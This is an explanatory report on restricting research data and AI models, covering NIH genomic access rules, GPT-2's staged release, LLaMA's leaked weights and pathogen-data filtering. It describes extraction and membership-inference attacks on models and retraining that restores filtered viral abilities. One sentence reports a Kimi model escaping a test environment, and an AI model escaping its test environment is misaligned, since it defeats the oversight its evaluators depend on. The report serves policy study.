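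Once the committee approves her request, the professor can use the data for a year. She can publish her findings without the committee's approval, as long as she credits the people who produced the data. Her paper can include pooled statistics, but according to NHGRI, NIH's genome institute, the committee must review any larger set she wants to release, for example on a website. At the end of the year she must either renew the project or close it with a progress report. If she closes it, she must destroy her copies of the data.

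NIH (2018) counted 42,292 approved requests for data by July of that year. NIH (2026) estimates that 1,123 investigators each make about four requests a year, or roughly 4,500 in total. It estimates that the forms for each request take the investigator 45 minutes and the university official half an hour, not counting the wait for approval. In comments that NIH published, one researcher reported that several committees answered within one to three business days, but that investigators had recently waited two months for the cancer institute's committee. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives an approval time of three to nine weeks for three long-running American health studies with data in dbGaP.

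NIH has less control over data after it approves access. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Some researchers had gone beyond their approved projects, unapproved people had used data, and intruders or faulty security had compromised servers. NIH learned of these violations from progress reports, whistleblowers and researchers who reported themselves. GAO found that NIH had no procedures for monitoring compliance comprehensively, so someone who downloaded data and broke the rules might never be caught. Some proposals for pathogen data would avoid this problem by keeping the files inside a secure research environment.

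### The 2025 rules on foreign access and AI models

In 2025 NIH added two restrictions that have less to do with what an individual applicant plans to study. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data starting April 4. These countries include China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. HHS OIG's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls* had earlier reported that NIH had not assessed the national security risks of giving foreign scientists access. A committee can no longer approve access for a university in Shanghai, even if every participant would have welcomed the project.

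A week earlier, NIH had restricted generative AI models trained on controlled-access data. Approved users already had to promise not to share the data or anything derived from them, and NIH decided that a generative model, including its weights, counts as derived data. It also warned that pasting the data into a public AI tool breaks the same promise. Researchers can still train models on the data if NIH has approved that use, and they can ask to renew a project that is about to end to keep using the model.

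NIH explained its reasoning that May in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). A generative model learns to produce data that resemble its training examples. Sometimes it memorises particular examples and can then reproduce them closely or exactly. Anyone with a copy of such a model might be able to extract a participant's data from it without applying to a committee. NIH cited research including a 2023 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recovered passages of training text from several language models, including the one behind ChatGPT.

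NIH also asked about membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Homer and colleagues answered the same question for pooled statistics. An attacker may succeed even if the model never reproduces anyone's record, because models often respond slightly differently to examples they were trained on. Developers can reduce both risks with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise during training. The technique usually makes the model less accurate.

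It is less clear how often a model trained on human genomes would leak its training data. The five works NIH cited deal with language models or with privacy methods for medicine in general. In 2008 NIH also acted after a method was demonstrated but had no known victims, and it reversed most of that decision ten years later. A model is harder to show to be safe than a table of frequencies, though, because nobody can inspect everything it might produce. NIH described its restrictions as a temporary pause, took comments until July 16, 2025, and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share such models.

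In December 2025, NIH issued a draft policy that would require controlled access for eleven types of human data and set minimum standards for the repositories that hold them. Repository staff would have to review each request in advance, check who was asking and restrict sharing with countries of concern, and the repository would have to meet a security standard. A website that only required users to register would not qualify. NIH would also narrow the Genomic Data Sharing Policy to human data, so it would no longer cover the genomes of animals, plants or microbes. The draft does not mention AI models.

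Comments closed on March 18, 2026, and NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 of them. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the security standard prevents scientists at poorer institutions from sharing data. Susan Tapert, who helps lead several large studies of young people's brains, objected that the standard was designed for government information that could affect national security, not for research records without names. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more worried about theft by China. FDD (2026) asked for strict cybersecurity and consistent enforcement of access rules, but also wanted NIH to lower the cost of compliance. AMIA (2026), an association of specialists in medical data, preferred rules based on each dataset's risk instead of its type, and asked NIH to support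 AI development inside controlled environments.

As of early December 2026, NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy or its promised guidance on generative models, so the temporary pause has lasted about 20 months.

### Refusing data for some topics

The rules so far mostly concern who can use the data and how securely. Refusing a qualified scientist because of the research topic is more contentious. James Lee, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who studies the genetics of behaviour, criticised such refusals in a 2022 article in the magazine *City Journal*. He wrote that he and colleagues at other institutions had met obstacles when they applied for data to study how intelligence, education and health are related. By his account, NIH sometimes withheld data on these traits because it considered research on their genetics stigmatising, and sometimes withdrew access it had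 already granted. He said none of the projects compared races or sexes.

Lee argued that predicting school results from genes need not stigmatise anyone more than predicting them from family background, which researchers do freely. He also thought the refusals blocked useful medical research, since education and intelligence are related to health. Another objection is that taxpayers fund the database, and a committee that can refuse a topic because of its possible social effects has a power over science that a journal editor lacks, since the refused scientist can't submit the same work elsewhere.

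One reply is that if volunteers agreed only to research on heart disease, NIH would break a promise to them by releasing their records for a study of intelligence, however valuable the study. People who feel deceived may also refuse to take part in future studies. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research, and later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. Arizona's university regents settled with 41 of them for $700,000 in 2010.

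Stigma is a separate argument for controlling access. If a study linked a small community to a disease or to low test scores, every member could suffer for it, including those who had refused to give a sample, so individual consent can't solve the problem. In its 2025 draft, NIH lists potentially stigmatising traits and "group harm" among the reasons for keeping data under controlled access, though it does not tell committees to reject particular research questions.

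The case for refusal is much stronger when it rests on consent than on stigma. A committee can compare a consent form with an application, but it has to guess at the social effects of a result that does not yet exist. It is also hard to know how often committees refuse access over stigma, because Lee described his own experience and that of colleagues, and stigma is not among the most common reasons for rejection that NIH lists. Refusals may not suppress the topic either. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a study of genes and educational attainment in about three million people, most of them customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe.

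Refusing access to data because of a study's topic is unusual in genetics, since it can serve to keep researchers from reaching a conclusion as well as to protect people's records. Restrictions on pathogen research can also serve to prevent findings, but in genetics the feared harm is social, and the committee reviewing the request has no equivalent of a classified briefing to help it judge.

### Guarded data and published findings

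Geneticists usually restrict who can use volunteers' records but let everyone read the results. *Genome-wide analysis of 439 mass spectrometry-based proteomic profiles*, which covers 15,035 people in Scotland, is a typical example. Anyone can download the pooled statistics, but other scientists who want the individual data must apply to the access committee of Generation Scotland, the project that recruited the volunteers, and normally wait up to six weeks. The British government also expects organisations to reserve human genomic data for approved users, as set out in the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

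NIH is tightening its rules on data while trying to make findings more open. On December 3, 2026, its director announced that NIH would soon propose that all researchers it supports post their results on preprint servers. These two efforts conflict little, since a published conclusion normally doesn't expose any volunteer. A scientist who doubts the conclusion can apply for the same records and check it.

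In practice, researchers publish less than the rules allow. *Is useful research data usually shared?* found that only 13% of 314 genome-wide studies shared their full pooled statistics. The proportion rose from 3% in 2010 to 23% in 2017. Studies that didn't share these statistics still published their main conclusions, but other scientists had less to build on.

Generative models are hard to classify under this arrangement because a trained model is a research result that other scientists want to use, as they would a finding, but it may also contain pieces of the records it learned from. For now NIH treats trained models as data, but a team that trains one on dbGaP records can still publish the training method, a paper about the model, and any code that contains no participant data.

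## How has machine learning handled results it feared to publish?

Machine learning researchers who worried about a result have mostly decided for themselves what to hold back and for how long. The field has never had a body like the NSABB or NIH's data access committees. Researchers have usually published the method and withheld something it produced, such as a trained model. Since about 2020, companies have also kept methods secret, often for business reasons.

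### Where the open default came from

A physicist set up the preprint server arXiv in 1991, and machine learning researchers later made it their main way to share papers. In 2001, about 40 editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned because its publisher charged for access, and they backed a free journal instead. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities that studies AI's effects on society, counts the move to open publishing among the field's major successes. It notes that researchers made the move despite significant pressure to stay with traditional journals.

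Public benchmarks strengthened the habit. A benchmark is a shared test, such as a set of photographs to label, on which rival teams can compare their programs. Anyone can check a score by rerunning the test, and a newcomer can start from the leader's code. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best systems on the ImageNet benchmark went from labelling about 70% of pictures correctly to about 98% in roughly five years. It attributes the field's progress partly to shared software and widely available datasets, which let researchers quickly repeat and extend each other's experiments.

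Academics and companies also benefited from openness. Academics need publications to advance, and a company whose free software becomes the standard gains influence over everyone who builds on it. The Partnership on AI lists both incentives, as well as the advantage a company gets from keeping an advance secret.

### The warning of 2018

The report by Brundage and colleagues was the first prominent call from within the field to reconsider this openness. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They considered only techniques that existed or seemed plausible within five years.

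"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mainly warned that AI could reduce the work and skill an attack requires. To trick a particular person, a fraudster has to research the victim and write a convincing message, which limits how many people the fraudster can target. If a program could do that work, the same fraudster could target thousands, and people without the skill could commit the same fraud. The report predicted similar effects in hacking, propaganda and drone attacks.

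*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four general recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they study, and should warn those affected when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual use, such as computer security. It should also bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

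*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) tentatively suggested exploring three changes to how research is published: risk assessments before publication in areas of special concern, licences that would give users access through a central provider, and arrangements for sharing work with some groups before others. Within a year OpenAI tried a version of the third. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the report, were among the seven people who signed OpenAI's announcement.

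### GPT-2 and staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a fairly small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening line for a page or more in fluent prose, although it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

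OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared misuses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data, and the training code. This mostly restricted a product, since the paper gave other researchers the general method.

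OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. It cited biotechnology and computer security as fields that had long debated responsible publication.

In May OpenAI adopted *staged release*, publishing larger versions of its model one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the experiment, explains that the gaps between versions allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

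| Parameters | Released in 2019 | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 14 | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| 355 million | May | Many groups could already train something similar |
| 774 million | August | Partners had studied the model, and more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 1.5 billion | November 5 | It was only slightly more convincing than the previous size, and others could use it to improve detection |

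OpenAI gave selected partners managed access to the two largest versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small difference between the top two scores made it more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

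#### Two students rebuild it

In August 2019, soon after the third release, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had any experience in language modelling. They collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had, removed duplicates and trained a model of the same size. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided it through a research programme. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested.

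The students argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if the model was hard to replicate. Since many others could do what they had done, they thought publishing their version would do little extra harm and would help people studying how to detect machine-written text. They had adapted code and settings from Grover, a similar model that researchers in Seattle had released that spring.

The capability of the full-sized model was therefore public after about six months, even though OpenAI kept its own weights private for almost nine. The restriction on the data failed more completely. The students published their collection of web pages as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it became the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Aaron Gokaslan,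 one of the students, thought it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original. OpenAI also benefited from it indirectly, since it built its detector for GPT-2's text on RoBERTa, a Facebook model whose developers had used OpenWebText.

#### What OpenAI found, and what its critics said

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model on November 5. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code or instructions for doing so, and no cases of it. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

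This result could mean that the delay worked, that people misused the model without being caught, or that the fear was exaggerated. The students' release somewhat supports the last explanation, because anyone could have used an equivalent model for more than two months before OpenAI reported. But two months is a short time to organise and detect a propaganda campaign, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

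Detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had earlier estimated that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A website using a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would make 50,000 false accusations for every million human-written posts.

Many prominent researchers opposed the original decision. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticised the laboratory for hinting at dangers without backing them up. But Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need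 historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

OpenAI's motive is hard to establish from outside. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and the publicity may have helped. But it eventually gave the whole model away, which a company protecting a product would have had little reason to do. The records fit the stated fear of misuse better than a commercial plan, although they cannot rule out a wish for attention.

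### Grover and the case for release

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI shared OpenAI's fear but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their model, Grover, could write whole news articles on request, and people rated propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it than in the human-written original. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued that publishing such generators was "critical", because Grover was also the best available tool for recognising its own articles.

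"Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested how well several programs could be trained to tell articles written by Grover from real ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Against articles from the largest Grover, a detector built from the same model was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 70% for the best detectors built from other models. The paper suggests that Grover did best because it could recognise traces of how its own text had been produced.

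The argument depends on defenders having the model the attacker uses, or something close to it. In a further test, the detector was about 50% accurate when it had only a few examples from the largest Grover. Adding articles by a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%. So defenders could get part of the benefit from a smaller model, which is a point in favour of staged release.

The team thought secrecy would achieve little anyway, because they estimated that an adversary could collect the data for about $10,000 and train the largest model for about $25,000. They still released the models in stages, putting the smaller versions online and at first giving the largest one only to researchers who applied. In September 2019 they made that public too, because several months had passed and other teams had released large models.

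In practice, the two teams behaved much alike. Both published smaller versions of their models first, shared the largest with selected researchers and released it within the year. The Grover team's motive is easier to see, because it was an academic group with no product to sell and it restricted its own model for a few months even though this somewhat reduced its influence. Two text generators from 2019 are too few cases to establish whether publication generally helps defenders more than attackers.

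### Rules for authors and conferences

After GPT-2, several groups tried to make decisions about publication less improvised. In 2018, Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, adopted a form of the idea in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. Researchers who thought the requirement did not apply to their work, as many theorists did, could say so in the statement.

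Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of the statements and found that authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with widely varying detail and certainty. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers. They concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance, and that the conference should have been more open about how it used the statements.

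Neither study could show whether the rule changed what people published. Both examined only accepted papers, so a researcher who considered the risks and abandoned a project would not appear in them. The rule also did not restrict anything, since an author could describe a serious danger and still publish in full. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed potential harms.

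The Partnership on AI began working on publication norms with OpenAI and others in 2019 and issued six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and think through its possible harms. It asked research leaders to review those harms earlier in a project and credit people who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to include discussion of consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that seem risky.

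The last recommendation comes closest to biology's practice, but nobody had the power to impose any of the recommendations. The Partnership on AI had also described how an individual could lose by acting carefully. A conference that requires open data might reject a team's paper because the team withheld its dataset for safety, or a competitor might launch the same system while the cautious team is still working on safeguards. The Partnership doubted that researchers were always the right people to judge risks, because few are trained in risk assessment. It also warned that a company could use a restrictive release policy to protect its intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly.

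Researchers with a dangerous result could still consider carefully, on their own, what to publish. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that a program for designing medicines could design toxic molecules instead. They had looked into this for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, and wrote the paper with two specialists in arms control and security. They published the warning and a general account of their work, but withheld the molecules. Urbina told *The Verge* that if his team could think of this, an adversary might already have done so, and that the team wanted to get ahead of the problem.

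They had separated what to publish from what to withhold much as the NSABB did in its first advice on H5N1. The separation was easier to maintain in their case because they controlled the only copies, and no journal or agency had to decide who should receive them. The security motive is clear for the molecules but less clear for the software, which the company owned and had commercial reasons to keep private anyway.

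### Weights that escaped

Developers who share weights with a few people risk losing control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to users through a website before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days after users got access.

A larger test came on February 24, 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta published a paper describing the method and the training data, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that excluded commercial use. It said this arrangement, which resembled dbGaP's, was meant to prevent misuse.

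About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. Meta asked websites to remove them, with little effect. By mid-March a Stanford University team had turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot for under $600, and hobbyists were running versions on laptops. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the release as poorly protected.

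A single recipient was enough to defeat the restriction on LLaMA's weights. NIH faces the same problem in principle with genetic records, but few people outside research want a stranger's genome, while thousands wanted a free language model. Anyone with suitable software could also use LLaMA's weights, whereas using genetic records takes specialist knowledge.

The initial restriction lasted about a week in practice, and Meta abandoned the policy within five months. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Meta seems to have concluded that openness was good business. It argued that outsiders could find problems and improve the model, and it also stood to gain if programmers built on its system rather than a competitor's.

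### Commercial secrecy

By then some of Meta's competitors were starting to restrict access to their models. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an interface, which it opened in June 2020. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few others could run such a large model, and it could respond more easily to misuse. It still published a long paper on how GPT-3 worked.

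In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the method too. Its report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data, computing power or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI had mostly avoided restricting knowledge in this way with GPT-2. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the main reason at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, nearly six years after GPT-2.

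Google was an even more striking case because it had published so much. Its researchers described the transformer, the design GPT-2 used, in an open paper in 2017, and competitors then used it to build rival products. By 2019, Google was reviewing research for potential abuse before sharing it, according to a statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya. The factors it weighed included the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and whether anything could reduce the risk.

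In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had begun to vet papers for commercial reasons as well. Current and former researchers said that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that staff needed more approvals to publish. Some said the company had become reluctant to publish findings that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, who may have had grievances, but it fits the incentives that the Partnership on AI described.

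The two H5N1 papers were also delayed by about six months, but in that dispute a government board gave its reasons publicly and changed its advice after hearing new evidence. Researchers outside Google DeepMind would not normally know that the company was delaying a paper, so they could not argue for its release.

A company can withhold one paper for safety and another for profit, or a single paper for both reasons. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence that a result was dangerous, though a result withheld for profit may still be dangerous. Commercial secrecy also means the field now restricts much more knowledge than one would expect from its debates about misuse.

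### Withheld and altered models in 2026

In 2026 safety again became a prominent reason for holding back new models. In April the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

On November 30 Anthropic went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until its filters against misuse improved. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, also helped to write the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement.

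Anthropic was restricting a product to which it sells access through an interface. It has never published the weights of its main models, so the pause affects customers who would have used the new ones but does not stop research inside the company. Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants companies to publish their safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them. OpenAI predicted a similar division in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected to publish less of its research in general but share more of its safety work.

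Like the botulinum researchers, Anthropic named a condition for ending its restriction. Outside laboratories could test whether the botulinum researchers' condition was met, but Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, because it adopted the restriction voluntarily.

Anthropic's motive is easier to document than most, because the company gave up sales of finished models for a stated reason. It may have gained in other ways. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, and that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. Amodei argues that responsible behaviour helps to attract staff and customers, and that this pushes competitors to copy it. If he is right, a safety decision can also be a good business decision, so outsiders can't tell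 which motive led to it by asking whether the company benefited.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, changed the model itself, because Anthropic's approach of filtering an interface doesn't protect a model that people can download. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training an existing model, Kimi K3, much further. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the added training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by November 4. Developers of some biological AI models have also left dangerous data out of training.

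Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. A model trained to program well probably learns much of what it needs for hacking. The released version scored within a point of one of Anthropic's best models on a coding test, so Moonshot gave up little of what most customers would pay for.

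The figures support the company's stated aim. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model on the hacking test, but would have scored higher without the cuts. Moonshot had other reasons to appear careful, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned chips and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment. Whatever Moonshot's motive, attackers could already download a model that scored higher on the same test.

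## What is being restricted where machine learning meets pathogen data?

Biologists who build AI models were removing risky material from training data well before Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two well-known models trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, left viruses out of the training data and measured how much worse the models then did on virus-related tasks. Other researchers have since proposed controls on the data, the finished models and papers about them, but few of these controls exist yet.

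### How a model learns from sequences

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. They also write DNA as a string, using four letters. A biological model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from text. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein model whose developers hid parts of each protein during training and had the model fill in the gaps. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, learns to predict the next letter in a sequence.

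The developers do not label what each letter does, but the model can still learn to guess well because evolution leaves patterns in the sequences. If one position in a protein holds the same amino acid in thousands of species, most changes there probably stop the protein from working. A model trained on those sequences will give the usual letter a high probability and the others low ones. Researchers can use these probabilities to judge a mutation, since one that makes the sequence much less likely has probably damaged the protein. They can also use the model to write new sequences. ESM3's developers used it to design a glowing protein that was only 58% similar to the closest known one.

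A model can learn only from the examples it gets. Someone who has read only English books can't finish a Finnish sentence, and a model trained without viral data should be similarly bad at predicting viral proteins. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets. Whoever controls those datasets therefore has some control over what future models can do.

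### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

In 2024 ESM3's developers released the weights of a small version of the model after removing 10.6 million sequences from its training data. Most of these sequences resembled viral proteins, and others came from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The developers also trained a model of the same size on the unfiltered data for comparison.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
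|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Ranking mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows show how closely the model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The filtered model scored 0.17 on viral proteins, about the same as a simple table of common amino-acid swaps, so it had learned almost nothing specific about those proteins. It did nearly as well as before on other proteins. The third row uses a different scale, also with a maximum of 1, and shows a much smaller loss, so a filter can remove most of one ability while leaving a related one nearly intact.

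The unfiltered model matters as a control because protein models tend to do worse on viral proteins even without filtering. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* found this pattern across 41 datasets on viral proteins and 33 on cellular proteins. One possible reason is that viral proteins are rare in ordinary training data. Without a matched unfiltered model, a developer could mistake this weakness for an effect of the filter.

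The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They found no correlation between the model's scores and how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a 2026 update, reports that when testers had the model generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

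Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and people had downloaded the models from the website Hugging Face more than 100,000 times by the time of the update. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training on viral data restored part of the missing ability. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that filtering the training data is not enough on its own.

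At an April 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology said that filtering out certain data makes a model less useful for developing treatments. She doubted that filtering would stop someone determined to cause harm, because they could retrain the model on other data.

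Developers also disagree about whether to filter at all. *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, was trained on data that included viruses that infect humans. Its developers judged the risk low, partly because these made up only 0.2% of the viruses in the data. The public website for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, blocks requests for certain viral proteins. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier tools.

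How much this matters now is uncertain. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in a laboratory that it worked. They found that AI helps much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, where practical skill remains a substantial barrier. But a model released today will still be available if that barrier falls.

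### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

If someone can restore a model's missing ability by training it on new data, another option is to control the data. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues from several fields proposed a five-tier scale for pathogen data, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presents the scale, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical and legal details. Bloomfield and colleagues chose to control data because computers and programming skills are widely available, while producing biological data is relatively expensive and takes expertise.

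The name is a deliberate reference to laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of numbers do not correspond. An experiment in a level 3 laboratory could produce data at any BDL.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Who could use them | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Data that show the general make-up of viruses infecting animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users who accept set conditions | Records of use, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
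| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity | As above, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular purpose | As above, plus a secure research environment |
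| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that could cause human pandemics and are more dangerous than natural strains | Users who have passed screening in advance | As above, plus stricter identity checks and fuller records |

The upper levels mostly cover *functional data*, which record both a virus's sequence and what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues think a model would need these data to learn which changes to the sequence make a virus more dangerous, because the effects of a change depend on complicated events in cells and bodies.

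The rules would apply only to newly created data. Jaime Yassif defended this limit in a February 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, arguing that removing public data from the internet would probably fail and could harm health systems that use it. She also thought most of the data needed to train future biological models did not exist yet. The US government may help produce some of this data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points to the Genesis Mission, a White House programme announced in late 2025 to build AI systems trained on very large scientific datasets.

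#### Secure research environments

For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that researchers work inside "trusted research environments." As in the arrangement Smith and Sandbrink describe, researchers would send in their code and never receive a copy of the data. The code would run on isolated computers, and staff would check the results before releasing them. English scientists already study patients' records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY.

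A secure environment would avoid a problem that auditors found at NIH, which has little way of knowing what approved users do with genetic data after downloading them. The environment can record every analysis, and staff can stop one that does not match the approved project. Staff would look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as private information. They would also prevent researchers from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights contain much of what a model has learned.

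Existing environments mostly support statistical analysis, which needs far less computing than training a large AI model. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the environments they propose would be expensive, and want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They also acknowledge that alerts for unusual behaviour produce false alarms unless the operator knows what normal use looks like, and that it may be impossible for researchers to complete a project without ever seeing the data they are using.

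#### Who would decide

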